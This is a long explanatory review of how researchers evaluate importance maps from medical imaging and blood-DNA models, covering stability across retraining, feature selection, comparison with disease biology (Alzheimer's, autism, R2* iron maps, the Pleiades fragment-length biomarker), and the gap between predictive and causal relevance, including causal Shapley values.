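*Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Singh, Sengupta and Lakshminarayanan, 2020) describes an early comparison of attribution methods under retraining, by Eitel and Ritter in 2019. They trained an Alzheimer's network several times in the same way and measured the distance between the average maps from different runs. The distance was about ten times smaller for gradient times input, guided backpropagation and LRP than for occlusion. LRP did best overall, and its ten highest-scoring regions also agreed most closely between runs.

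This result looks less impressive given LRP's many false positives on scans with a known answer, and the two findings may have the same cause. If a method tends to highlight high-contrast structures such as the ventricles, its maps will look alike after every retraining because the contrast in the scans stays the same.

### When methods agree but folds differ

*MAC-Net* (Rahman, Orka and colleagues, 2026) varied both the attribution method and the data split. Its network predicted the cognitive scores of 6,500 healthy children from brain activity during a memory task and a reward task. The network explained 27.7% of the variation in overall cognition, compared with 17.8% for the best model that used only age, sex, scanner, head size and movement.

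Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and gradient times input ranked the features almost identically, with rank correlations above 0.996. The three methods have a lot in common, however. All of them used the average child as the baseline, and for a linear model all three reduce to the same formula:

scoreᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

Near-perfect agreement may therefore mean only that the network was close to linear over the range of the data. Rahman and colleagues note that the methods are closely related and that their agreement does not establish biological validity. Methods with different assumptions agree much less often, as in the multiple sclerosis scans, where two groups of methods gave opposite results for the ventricles.

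Rankings varied noticeably from fold to fold. The researchers conclude that the broad set of leading regions is more reproducible than their exact order. They point out that the leading regions had non-zero importance in all five folds, but this is weak evidence because they averaged absolute scores, so any feature the network uses at all will score above zero. Each network trained on three of the five folds, so any two training sets shared one or two thirds of their children. Rankings from entirely separate samples would probably have differed more.

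Kropiunig and Sørensen (2025) also compared methods, focusing on correlated features. They used ensembles of decision trees to predict age and fluid intelligence from brain measurements in UK Biobank. Some of the methods they compared treat features as independent, while others account for correlations. Average brightness in subcortical regions was consistently important for predicting age. This consistency is more informative than agreement among three gradient methods, because methods that handle correlations differently should diverge when features are correlated. But it still only shows that the methods agree about a model, and another model might divide the importance differently.

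### The connections that researchers discard

Before training a model, researchers often keep only the features most strongly associated with the outcome, then interpret those features as the brain network behind it. Adkinson, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026), in *Feature selection leads to divergent neurobiological interpretations of brain-based machine learning biomarkers*, tested this practice on more than 12,000 people from four datasets. Using only the training data, they ranked all brain connections by the strength of their association with the outcome, divided them into ten equal groups, and trained a separate model on each.

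Connections that researchers would normally discard often predicted about as well as the ones they would keep. In one dataset, the correlation between predicted and actual executive function was 0.33 for the top group, 0.32 for the second and 0.31 for the sixth. When the researchers applied these models to another cohort, the correlation was 0.14 for the top group and 0.13 for the ninth.

Since no connection belonged to more than one group, the models had to use different connections. They also mostly involved different brain systems, which the grouping did not require. When the researchers added up the connections within and between large-scale brain networks, the profile of one group explained on average only 13% of the variation in the profile of another. For the executive function models, the profile of the first group explained 0.5% of the variation in that of the third. Links between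 visual association areas and the frontoparietal network were prominent in the first group and much less so in the next four. A paper based on the third group alone would therefore have highlighted different brain systems from a paper based on the first, although its model would have been nearly as accurate.

Discarded connections compared less well with the top group in other analyses. With ridge regression, the top group predicted best and accuracy declined down the ranking. Some outcomes were also barely predictable. For a questionnaire about autistic traits, the second to seventh groups slightly outperformed the first, with correlations of 0.15 to 0.16 against 0.14. But all these models had larger squared errors than predicting the average score for everyone, so the differences between them mean little.

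Adkinson and colleagues argue that weak signals spread across the whole brain deserve more attention. Another possibility is that many connections carry the same signal, as the two hippocampi do in the example. Either way, a feature's absence from the final model is not evidence that it is unrelated to the outcome. The same is true of the connections missing from the autism network of Vidya and colleagues, who discarded most connections before training.

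Selection can also make the scores themselves less stable. *Network-level enrichment provides a framework* found that in models predicting age from brain connections, keeping only the connections most correlated with age reduced both accuracy and reliability. Adkinson and colleagues, however, found that selection improved the accuracy of ridge regression, so its effect on accuracy evidently depends on the data and the model.

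### Consensus features in autism

One response to this variation is to report only the features that recur. Mellema, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible neuroimaging features for diagnosis of autism spectrum disorder with machine learning*, trained 12 types of model on 15 combinations of brain measurements from 418 autistic people and 497 controls. For most combinations they tried 50 settings of each model, so that no type benefited from more careful tuning. A small deep network did best, with an area under the curve of 0.80 on held-out participants.

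To find consensus, they then took the five best networks for each of three atlases, which divided the brain into 64, 122 and 197 regions, and ranked the features by median permutation importance. Next, they compared the top 15 features across the atlases. Connections involving motor areas appeared most often, and connections of the somatosensory cortex and cerebellum also recurred. No measure of brain structure ranked in the top 15.

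Using the median limits the influence of any one network, and using three atlases tests the effect of one preprocessing choice. However, all five networks learned from the same people, so this part of the analysis did not test new patients. Without further training, the best network scored 0.86 and 0.79 on two outside collections, ABIDE I and ABIDE II. This is good evidence that its predictions transfer, but it does not establish that a network trained on ABIDE would rank the same connections first. Models rarely do better on an outside collection than on their own test set, so it would be worth confirming that the collections have no participants in common.

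Some of the consensus connections did not differ significantly between autistic people and controls. Mellema and colleagues presume that these connections matter only in combination with others, and they could be suppressors. Sex and imaging site also ranked high in one of the models that combined connections with brain structure and in models trained on structure alone, but site cannot be a feature of autism, however consistently a model relies on it.

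In *Identification of robust and interpretable brain signatures of autism*, Supekar, Ryali and colleagues (2021) tested stability across cohorts more directly. Their network takes changing brain signals as input instead of a table of correlations. They trained it on children from ABIDE and applied it without further training to a separate Stanford cohort. They report that it classified children accurately in both cohorts, which together included 1,004 children. In both, the features that best distinguished autistic children came from the default mode network, which is most active at rest, and from systems that process voices and faces. One region of the default mode network, the posterior cingulate cortex, also predicted the severity of social and communication difficulties in both cohorts.

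Finding the same regions in two cohorts is stronger evidence than agreement between folds, because the cohorts differed in age, symptoms and scanning protocol. But the same trained network produced both sets of scores. As with the Alzheimer's networks and the Australian patients, a fixed network's map may change little between cohorts even if a newly trained network would give a different map.

Each autism team presents its features as robust or reproducible, but the teams emphasise different parts of the brain. Mellema and colleagues point to motor connections and the cerebellum, Supekar and colleagues to the default mode network and the processing of voices and faces, and Vidya and colleagues to the visual areas. The findings overlap somewhat, since Mellema and colleagues also saw altered connections within the default mode network. The studies used different inputs and age groups, so they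 need not contradict one another.

### Stable errors

If a feature's importance score changes whenever the network is trained on new patients, the score cannot support a biological claim about that feature. It depends too much on which patients or starting weights the researchers used. A claim about a group of features may still hold, as it does for the medial temporal lobe in Alzheimer's disease. An unstable score is also not evidence that a feature is irrelevant, since each hippocampus in the example contains nearly all of the signal.

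High stability is necessary for an accurate score but does not guarantee one. Chen and colleagues make this precise by supposing that each feature has a true importance and splitting the expected error into two parts:

average squared error = (average score − true importance)² + variance of the score across samples

Better stability reduces only the variance part of the squared error. If a connection's true importance is 0 and every sample gives it a score of 0.5, the variance is 0 but the squared error is 0.25, and collecting more patients will not reduce it.

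Repeating an analysis can expose only errors that depend on what the researchers changed. A new random seed leaves every flaw in the data in place. A new cohort should expose a quirk of one hospital's scanner, but not a problem that all the hospitals share. If autistic participants move their heads more than controls at every site, the connections that movement distorts could top the ranking in every cohort. Processing every scan with the same software can have a similar effect, as with the rim around the brain in Chen's structural map of autism. To test for these errors, researchers could match the groups on head movement or process the scans with different software, then train new networks and check whether the same features still rank highest.

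## Checking importance scores against disease biology

Retraining cannot expose an error that every new network repeats, so researchers also compare importance maps with evidence from outside the network. They usually check whether earlier research has linked the highlighted regions to the disease. Martin, Townend and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable machine learning for dementia*, reviewed 92 studies and found that researchers judged their maps informally in this way in 41 of the 58 imaging studies assessed on this point. Researchers designed statistical tests of the highlighted regions in only seven studies.

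A map that matches people's expectations is plausible, but not necessarily faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), on models that process language, defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people. It warns that many researchers confuse plausibility with faithfulness, although an explanation can have either one without the other.

### Overlap with a meta-analysis

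*Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns* (Wang, Honnorat and colleagues, 2022) measured how well its heatmaps agreed with a meta-analysis instead of judging them by eye. The meta-analysis, which was independent of ADNI, covered 77 studies that had looked for differences in brain tissue voxel by voxel. Those studies included 3,817 people and reported 773 affected locations, which the researchers merged into a single map of significant clusters.

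They tried 32 versions of a convolutional network on ADNI scans of 250 patients and 252 controls, after removing everything except grey matter. The best version was 87% accurate. They then followed these steps for each attribution method:

1. Draw a map for every person, average the maps, and take absolute values.
2. Smooth the average map by 16 different amounts, and keep an unsmoothed copy.
3. Cut each of the 17 versions at 50 thresholds, which gives 850 black-and-white maps.
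4. Calculate the Dice coefficient between each of these and the meta-analysis, and report the highest.

Guided Grad-CAM, one of the three methods, sharpens an enlarged Grad-CAM map by multiplying it by a guided backpropagation map. The researchers also tested the weights of a linear classifier with 81% accuracy.

| Map | Best Dice coefficient | Smoothing used |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.550 | 4 mm |
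| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.540 | 8 mm |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 0.502 | 7 mm |
| Linear classifier, weights | 0.479 | 12 mm |

If two maps are the same size, a Dice coefficient of 0.55 means that 55% of the highlighted voxels lie inside the meta-analysis clusters. The clusters cover only a small part of the brain, so this overlap is much greater than randomly scattered voxels would give. The best maps from all three methods also highlighted the hippocampus on both sides.

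LRP beat the linear classifier's weights by only 0.023. Wang, Honnorat and colleagues later reported a much lower Dice coefficient, 0.363, for the linear classifier's activation patterns in *Quantifying Deep Learning Interpretability in Alzheimer's Disease Research* (2025). This is surprising because the pattern correction should bring the weights closer to the differences between patients and controls that the meta-analysis summarises. The coefficient may be lower because the pattern covers all the tissue that shrinks along with the hippocampus, whereas the meta-analysis keeps only clusters around the locations that studies reported most consistently. If so, the Dice coefficient favours compact maps, and a map could score higher by leaving out tissue that the disease affects.

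The reported coefficients are also best cases, because the researchers used the meta-analysis both to choose among the 850 versions and to score the chosen one. Smoothing alone raised the coefficient by up to 0.19 for integrated gradients and by more than 0.3 for the linear weights. Wang and colleagues defend the search by saying that nobody knows how much smoothing the meta-analysis contains. That is a fair reason to try several amounts, but it doesn't show how well a map with no information about Alzheimer's disease would score after the same search.

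### Iron in the basal ganglia

With an ordinary structural scan, it is unclear whether a network relied on tissue loss or on a change in brightness. In *Explainable concept mappings of MRI*, Tinauer, Damulina and colleagues (2024) therefore used maps of R2*, the rate at which the MRI signal fades. In grey matter this rate rises with iron concentration, and iron accumulates in deep grey matter in Alzheimer's disease.

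They used 226 scans from 117 patients and 226 from 219 controls of similar age and sex, all taken with the same protocol. They trained a network 30 times with Graz+, the method described earlier that rewards the network for placing importance inside the brain. Its balanced accuracy averaged 75.6%.

They used concept relevance propagation to separate the patterns the network had learned. This variant of LRP passes relevance back through one channel of a late layer at a time, so each channel has its own map. The researchers call each channel a concept and analysed the four most important from the best training run. Importance was highest in and around the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures that includes the putamen, caudate and pallidum. Direct measurements partly agreed with this result. In the left putamen, for example, the median R2* was 30.1 per second in patients and 27.5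 in controls.

In detail, the importance scores matched the R2* measurements less well. R2* in the pallidum did not differ significantly between patients and controls on either side, yet the importance of the left pallidum differed between the groups in all four concepts. In the top-ranked concept, the importance of the right basal ganglia was almost the same in both groups, even though R2* there differed. The direction of the group difference also varied by concept, with the left basal ganglia more important in controls' scans for three concepts and in patients' scans for one.

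A reasonable explanation for the varying direction is that some channels respond to low iron as a sign of health and others to high iron as a sign of disease. But if higher importance in either group counts as agreement, it is hard to say what would count as disagreement. The pallidum also had the highest R2* of the measured regions, more than twice that of the hippocampus. This may partly explain its importance, since the study used an LRP rule that tends to highlight high-contrast structures.

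Tinauer and colleagues took the regional measurements from the same people and the same kind of R2* maps that they used for the network. Their comparison is therefore some evidence that the network used a difference in the data, but it cannot independently confirm that iron increases in Alzheimer's disease. Earlier tissue studies provide better evidence for that.

### The argument from agreement

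Comparisons like these rely on an argument with four premises:

1. Earlier research has correctly identified regions that the disease affects.
2. An accurate network will use those regions.
3. The map highlights them.
4. The map would probably not highlight them if the network did not use them.

The map therefore probably reflects what the network uses. Some readers go further and infer that the disease also affects any other regions the map highlights.

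Earlier research is most trustworthy for Alzheimer's disease, but even there it is not fully independent of the maps. All 77 studies in the meta-analysis used structural MRI, as the network did, so if alignment software tends to misplace the tissue of shrunken brains, the same error could appear in both. Diagnoses based partly on scans can also build the same finding into both the earlier research and the network. Tinauer and colleagues note in their skull-stripping study that hippocampal shrinkage is widely used to distinguish Alzheimer's disease from other conditions.

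The studies also share participants. In the 2023 review by Martin and colleagues, 67 of the 92 studies used ADNI, so their agreement partly reflects data from the same people. Earlier research gives much less guidance for autism. Munroe and colleagues found little overlap between the regions highlighted in different perturbation studies, although motor regions came up often. Because these findings vary so much, almost any importance map will match some of them.

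An accurate network may also rely on a shortcut instead of the known regions. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes the general point that prior knowledge is independent of the model. If a network relied on the edge left by skull stripping, an unfaithful map highlighting the hippocampus would overlap more with the meta-analysis than a faithful map highlighting the edge.

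Whether a map matches the known disease regions depends on how broadly those regions are defined. Böhle and colleagues (2019) counted medial temporal, frontal and parietal areas as known sites of Alzheimer's disease, which together make up a large part of the brain. The regions whose importance rose most in patients relative to controls included the hippocampus and amygdala, but also the transverse temporal gyrus, which contains the primary auditory cortex and is not a typical early site of the disease. A summary saying that the map highlights the temporal lobe would be accurate but would leave out this difference.

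In the same study, the correlation between hippocampal volume and importance was −0.56 when the researchers set LRP's β to 0, and −0.36 when they set it to 1. They took this as a reason to prefer values near 0. However, researchers can't use agreement with hippocampal volume to test the maps if they have already used it to choose the setting.

Researchers may also report only the comparisons that show agreement. A functional MRI study described by Munroe and colleagues reported weaker results too, which lets readers judge how often the method agrees with earlier findings. It compared LRP maps with a meta-analysis for four kinds of picture that participants had viewed. The maps generally matched the meta-analysis for bodies and faces but less well for places and tools.

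The weakest premise is that an unfaithful map would probably not match the disease biology. A region can have a high total score just because it is large or high in contrast. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) quotes a warning that confirmation bias can lead people to interpret highlighted edges as the reason for a prediction.

A short calculation shows how much this matters:

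odds that the map is faithful, after a match = odds before × P(match if faithful) / P(match if unfaithful)

Suppose a reader gives an importance map a 50% chance of being faithful, and a faithful map would match the literature 90% of the time. If an unfaithful map would match 60% of the time, a match raises that chance to only 60%. If an unfaithful map would match 5% of the time, a match raises it to about 95%. Few studies estimate how often an unfaithful map would match, so readers cannot tell how much a match should raise their confidence.

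Even a strong match with known disease biology is weak evidence that the other highlighted regions are affected. Suppose a map highlights ten regions, seven of which are known to be affected by the disease. Outside evidence supports only those seven, so the 70% match rate can't be taken as the chance that each of the other three is affected. A method that highlighted every affected region plus three unaffected, high-contrast ones would produce the same map.

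Martin and colleagues found that most of the dementia studies they reviewed had no way to assess highlighted brain regions that had no known link to the disease. One study, by Qiu and colleagues, compared its results with brain tissue examined after death, but the tissue came from only 11 people, too few to draw significant conclusions.

### What a fair comparison needs

A null map shows how well a map would match if it had no relevant information. Shuffling voxels at random makes the test too easy because real brain maps are smooth. *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation* reports that nearby areas resemble one another, typically over tens of millimetres, partly for biological reasons and partly because researchers smooth their data. Two unrelated maps can therefore overlap substantially by chance.

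The spin test keeps this smoothness. In *Transcriptional cartography integrates multiscale biology of the human cortex*, the researchers randomly rotated one of the two cortical surface maps 1,000 times and recalculated the match each time. If only 10 of the 1,000 rotated maps match as well as the original, chance is an unlikely explanation. The test is designed for the cortical surface, so comparisons that depend on the hippocampus or basal ganglia need a three-dimensional equivalent.

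Rotation does not control for contrast, because it moves bright structures to new places. To address this, researchers could train networks on the same scans with shuffled diagnoses and map their importance scores. They could also map a network trained to predict age. If its maps overlapped with the Alzheimer's meta-analysis by 0.5, an overlap of 0.55 for the diagnostic network would be weak evidence of anything specific to the disease. Every null map should go through the same search over smoothing and thresholds, since picking the best of 850 versions also increases the overlap of a meaningless map.

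A fair comparison also needs a simple baseline. For Wang and colleagues, a natural choice would be a voxel-by-voxel comparison of grey matter in the same 502 people. If that reached a Dice coefficient of 0.60, the network's maps might still be faithful, but the simpler method would be better for finding where the disease affects the brain. A linear classifier is a less suitable baseline for this purpose because its weights can include suppressors.

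Finally, researchers should fix their prediction in advance, including the regions, the amount of smoothing, the threshold and the direction of the effect. Wang and colleagues could have chosen the smoothing and threshold using half of the studies in the meta-analysis, then measured the overlap with the other half.

Predicting an outcome that nobody knows yet is a harder test of a relevance map than matching known anatomy, because the map can turn out to be wrong about a particular person. Leonardsen and colleagues used these maps to follow people with mild cognitive impairment, some of whom go on to develop dementia. People with high disease scores from the network have more relevance to distribute across the map and are probably also more likely to decline, so the map is useful only if it predicts decline better than the score alone.

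### From a blood test to fragment length

In 2026, two companies tried to learn something new about Alzheimer's disease by inspecting a diagnostic model. Prima Mente had built Pleiades, a model of human DNA and its methylation (chemical tags that help control which genes are active). *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* reports that the largest version has 7 billion parameters and describes the training data as proprietary. Goodfire, which sells tools for inspecting AI models, examined how Pleiades detected Alzheimer's disease from blood. The results below come from the companies' own account, Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*.

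Blood contains short fragments of DNA, many of them released by dying cells. Prima Mente trained a classifier on top of Pleiades using blood DNA fragments from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had Alzheimer's disease. Patients and controls were similar in age and sex. The classifier used only fragments from parts of the genome where methylation differs between cell types relevant to the disease.

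Goodfire first found that it could easily recover each fragment's methylation and length from the model's last layer, but this did not show that the classifier used them. The team then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Gradients from the diagnosis back to these features suggested that nine of them accounted for most of the classifier's performance. All nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

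The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, so they were not simply confirming what they already believed. They tested fragment length by building a much simpler model:

1. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 parts of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate features.
2. Within each person, they replaced the values of each measure by their ranks across the 354 parts, to reduce differences between batches of samples.
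3. They resampled the training group 100 times and kept the 11 features selected in at least 90 of the resamples.
4. They fitted a logistic regression to these features and tested it on 25 people from a separate cohort called OPTIMA.

They repeated the procedure with measures of methylation and with estimates of which cell types the fragments came from.

| Features | Area under the curve, 25 new people | 95% confidence interval |
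|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

This is a better test than checking whether a map looks right. The simple classifier uses fragment length directly, so its result does not depend on whether the sparse autoencoder or the gradients were faithful. OPTIMA also differed from the training cohort in age, method of diagnosis and possibly sample handling, so a quirk found only in the Oxford samples would probably not have appeared in OPTIMA.

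The main weakness is the small test set. If OPTIMA supplied 12 patients and 13 controls, moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the area under the curve by 0.08. The intervals for fragment length and methylation overlap widely, so the data do not show that fragment length generalises better. The 100 resamples all came from the same 81 people, and the account does not state whether the team fixed the whole procedure before looking at the OPTIMA results.

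Parts of the study still rely on plausibility. When the researchers plotted how Pleiades represents DNA fragments of different lengths, they found a curve with notable points near 147 and 167 base pairs. The DNA wrapped around a nucleosome, the protein spool that packages it, is about 147 base pairs long, or 167 with a short linker. But the results section describes a minimum of curvature at 167, while the discussion section describes peaks at both lengths. The researchers interpret the point at 167 as biologically meaningful whether they describe it as a minimum or a peak.

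They also report that the selected parts of the genome lie near genes plausibly related to Alzheimer's disease, including known risk genes. But the candidates came from cell types chosen for their relevance to the disease, so many random selections might also lie near such genes. Drawing random sets of 11 features from the 2,478 candidates and counting nearby risk genes would show how many to expect by chance.

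Sample handling is the most worrying rival explanation. If blood stands for a long time before processing, white blood cells can break down and add their own DNA, often in longer pieces. Blood from clinic patients and research-centre volunteers might be processed after different delays. The ranking step removes some of these effects but not all. For example, if average fragment lengths in three parts of the genome are 160, 165 and 170 base pairs, adding 5 to all three leaves the ranks unchanged, but adding 12 to only the first, because that part is typical of white blood cells, moves it from lowest to highest. The selected features did include some from immune cells. If handling differed in the same way in both cohorts, testing on OPTIMA would not reveal the problem.

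General cell death is another possibility. Fragment length partly reflects how cells die, and *Computational Methods and Challenges in Cell-Free DNA Analysis for Multi-Cancer Early Detection* (2026) cites work linking DNA fragmentation to apoptosis, a common form of programmed cell death. People with Alzheimer's disease may have more infections, frailty or other illnesses than controls, and any of these could change the mixture of fragments. The classifier would then be detecting poor health rather than anything specific to Alzheimer's.

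Goodfire tested whether the final classifier was detecting a signal common to all brain degeneration by applying it to a Parkinson's disease dataset. The area under the curve was 0.51, or about chance, which is some evidence against this explanation. But a classifier can also fail on a new dataset because the laboratory prepared the samples differently. The result would be more convincing if the dataset had included Alzheimer's patients and the classifier had still identified them. The test also does not rule out that the classifier detects other illnesses that are more common in people with Alzheimer's than in people with Parkinson's.

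Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may track either real pathology or a confounder, and presents its method as a way to decide which hypotheses to test. That description is reasonable, but fragment length was already an active topic in cancer detection, so someone could have tried it for Alzheimer's disease without inspecting a model. The study did not address whether fragment length plays any part in causing the disease.

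Goodfire's promotional customer story, *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection*, says that experimental validation is under way and a publication will follow. The trade publication GEN reports that Prima Mente is also using Pleiades in a clinical study at 15 UK sites. To distinguish between the rival explanations, researchers would need to process everyone's blood the same way, without knowing the diagnoses, and include people who have other illnesses but no dementia.

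## Predictive relevance and causal relevance

A feature has predictive relevance if it helps to predict the diagnosis, and causal relevance if changing it in the patient would change the disease. Even a perfect importance score measures only predictive relevance. Suppose the follow-up studies show that DNA fragment length is a specific sign of Alzheimer's disease. It would then make a useful blood test, but nobody would try to cure the disease by changing the length of the fragments, which are mostly debris from dead cells.

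### Causes and mechanisms

The most widely used definition of a cause in this field comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, apply it to brain data. X is a cause of Y if the probabilities for Y depend on the value that someone gives X from outside:

P(Y | do(X = x)) differs for different values of x

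This can be very different from P(Y | X = x), which describes people whose X happens to be x. People with grey hair are more likely to have dementia, but dyeing their hair would not lower their risk.

The philosopher James Woodward proposed a related definition in 2003, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* presents as an alternative to Pearl's. One of Woodward's conditions for a clean intervention on X is that it must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. For example, if a drug protected the hippocampus and also cleared amyloid, an improvement in patients would not show that protecting the hippocampus had helped.

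A mechanism is the way a cause produces its effect. *Thinking about mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities, organized such that they are productive of regular changes". An earlier definition by Stuart Glennan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, also requires parts that interact to produce the behaviour. On the standard account of Alzheimer's disease, the parts include enzymes that cut a larger protein, the resulting fragments that clump together, and the neurons that die.

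People can establish a cause without knowing the mechanism. Naval doctors knew that citrus fruit cured scurvy long before anyone knew about vitamin C. At best, an importance map identifies one part of a mechanism. A map that highlights the hippocampus does not show what happens there, what causes it, or what effects it has.

### A perfect score for the wrong feature

Suppose half of all people have a pathology P. The disease D and brain shrinkage A each match P with probability 0.9, independently of each other once P is known. So 90% of people with the pathology have the disease and 90% have the shrinkage, compared with 10% of people without it. The scan shows A but not P, and A has no effect on D:

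D ← P → A

Someone with shrinkage has the pathology with probability 0.9, and someone without shrinkage has it with probability 0.1. The probability of disease is therefore

P(D | A present) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

P(D | A absent) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

A network could diagnose 82% of people correctly from shrinkage alone. Now suppose a treatment prevents shrinkage in everyone and does nothing else. Half of them still have the pathology, so

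P(D | do(A absent)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

This is the same as without the treatment. Preventing the pathology instead would lower the probability of disease to 0.1.

Even a perfect importance score would rank A first, because nothing else on the scan bears on the diagnosis. Real scores have many faults, as the watermark experiment of Clark and colleagues showed, but those faults do not cause this result. A would also pass the other checks described so far: it differs between patients and controls, retrained networks would rely on it again, and it would appear in the anatomical literature as a sign of the disease.

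More data of the same kind would not help. Suppose shrinkage itself causes a second disease. Half of all people have the shrinkage, and the disease occurs in 82% of people with it and 18% of people without it. The scans and diagnoses would have the same statistics as before, so training would produce the same network with the same importance scores. But preventing shrinkage would now lower the proportion of people with the disease from 50% to 18%. No method that examines only the network and its training data can tell these two diseases apart.

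### Reading a disease from its effects

Diagnosis usually works backwards, from the effects of a disease to the disease. Researchers call this kind of prediction anticausal, a term associated with *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012). *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* (2025) gives the example of chest X-rays from several hospitals:

disease → image ← hospital

A scan may, however, show the cause of a disease, such as the blocked artery that led to a stroke. If clinicians look at the scan before making a diagnosis, shrinkage is a cause of the label, though this does not make it a cause of the disease.

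Training rewards a network for using whatever predicts the label best, and late consequences often do this better than early causes. Suppose the pathology also leaves a faint trace T on the scan, which matches P with probability 0.6. The probability of disease is then:

| | Trace present | Trace absent |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage present | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Shrinkage absent | 0.21 | 0.16 |

The best diagnosis depends only on shrinkage, because the trace never moves the probability across 0.5. Shuffling the shrinkage values among people lowers accuracy from 82% to 50%, a permutation importance of 32 percentage points. Shuffling the trace values does not change accuracy, so the trace has an importance of 0 even though it is the only direct sign of the pathology.

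Amyloid similarly predicts diagnosis less well than hippocampal volume. In the Alzheimer's training sample described at the start, diagnosing everyone by the amyloid test would give a balanced accuracy of about 77%, compared with 88% for hippocampal volume in the German sample. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but there is good reason to expect a gap, since amyloid builds up years before symptoms and many people who test positive are still well. This early buildup makes amyloid a more plausible cause of the disease, even though it makes the test less accurate at identifying who is ill now.

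### Models in both directions

Weichwald and colleagues worked out what researchers can infer about causes from two kinds of model. A decoding model predicts the condition from the brain data, as a diagnostic network does. An encoding model predicts the brain data from the condition. A simple example is comparing the average hippocampus of patients and controls. A feature is relevant for encoding if it varies with the condition, and relevant for decoding if removing only that feature would make the best possible prediction worse.

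The inference also depends on whether the condition is a stimulus or a response. Researchers can randomly assign a stimulus, such as a sound, which comes before the brain activity, but not a response, such as a hand movement, which comes after it. Weichwald and colleagues give the rules for both. A disease fits neither description because nobody assigns it at random and it may come before or after a change in the brain. The last column extends their reasoning to diseases.

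| Relevant for encoding | Relevant for decoding | Stimulus | Response | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An effect of the stimulus | Possibly a cause | Cause, effect or product of a shared cause |
| Yes | No | An indirect effect only | Not a direct cause | No direct link in either direction |
| No | Yes | Not an effect, but gives context | Not a cause, but gives context | Neither cause nor effect, but gives context |
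| No | No | Not an effect | Not a cause | Neither cause nor effect |

A feature that "gives context" helps to interpret another feature, as a suppressor does.

An encoding model alone is enough to identify the effects of a randomised stimulus. Randomisation rules out the other explanations for a difference, namely that the brain activity influenced the stimulus or that something else influenced both. A decoding model alone settles nothing in either setting. Suppose region 2 drives region 1, and region 1 produces the response:

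region 2 → region 1 → response

Region 2 is a cause, but a decoding model that has region 1 does not need it. Similarly, a diagnostic network that receives data on a late step in a disease may not use data on the step that started it.

Combining encoding and decoding models can reveal more than using either alone. If a feature varies with the condition but does not help to decode it, the other features account for the whole association, so the feature has no direct link to the condition. In the numerical example, shrinkage is relevant for both encoding and decoding, which rules out no causal explanation. If researchers add an accurate test for the pathology, shrinkage stops helping to predict the disease. They can then correctly conclude that shrinkage is not a direct cause, but only because they measured the right additional variable.

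Weichwald and colleagues combined encoding and decoding analyses of EEG recordings from 17 healthy men, who received on-screen instructions either to rest or to plan an arm movement. They measured the strength of the alpha rhythm in six components of the signal. All six differed between resting and planning, so the instruction affected all of them. Only two components, in the sensorimotor and visual areas, were relevant for decoding the instruction from the signal. The researchers concluded that the instruction affected at least one of these two directly and the other four only indirectly.

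That conclusion makes anatomical sense, but it is fragile because it treats a failure to find an effect as evidence of no effect. The researchers counted a component as irrelevant if its p-value across the group was above 0.10, and one of the four was at 0.126. Decoding accuracy was as low as 53% for one participant, so the models could easily have missed a weak contribution. Weichwald and colleagues acknowledge that more data could overturn such a result.

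The rules also assume that causal effects never cancel exactly. If damage to a region raised the risk of disease by one route and lowered it equally by another, the region would look unrelated to the disease. An importance score from a network trained on whole scans is also not a proper test of relevance for decoding. If the two hippocampi carry nearly the same signal, each can seem unnecessary while the other is available. Weichwald and colleagues suggest reducing the number of features before training, but warn that this can discard causally relevant information.

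If all the variables follow a joint normal distribution, the pattern correction described earlier turns a linear decoding model into an encoding model, so researchers can apply the combined rules after training only the decoding model.

### Causal Shapley values

Several methods try to account for causes in the importance score itself. The dispute about them began with the choice between the interventional and observational Shapley values described earlier. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the choice is a causal question with a simple answer. They distinguish the patient's actual hippocampus from the hippocampal volume entered into the model. Changing the entered value leaves the other inputs unchanged, as interventional Shapley values assume.

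Because a program's inputs always cause its output, Janzing and colleagues can make their argument without knowing how the brain works, but the argument therefore supports no conclusion about the brain. They state that they are not discussing causal relations between features in the outside world, where the predicted attribute may cause the features.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, object that this ignores indirect effects. A gene may influence a prediction strongly by changing a measurement that the model uses, yet score 0 because the model does not use the gene itself. They therefore drop the separation between real features and program inputs. Their method sets the features in S to the patient's values and lets the other features respond as they would in the world:

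value of S = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

Here f is the model's output, and the rest of the Shapley calculation stays the same.

Suppose x₁ is amyloid load and x₂ is shrinkage, both measured from an average of 0. The disease score is simply x₂, so the model ignores amyloid. In the data, average shrinkage is half the amyloid load, and a patient has x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 2. The causal Shapley values depend on why amyloid and shrinkage go together:

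| Assumed relation | Score for amyloid | Score for shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| Amyloid causes shrinkage | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Shrinkage causes amyloid | 0 | 2 |
| Something else causes both | 0 | 2 |
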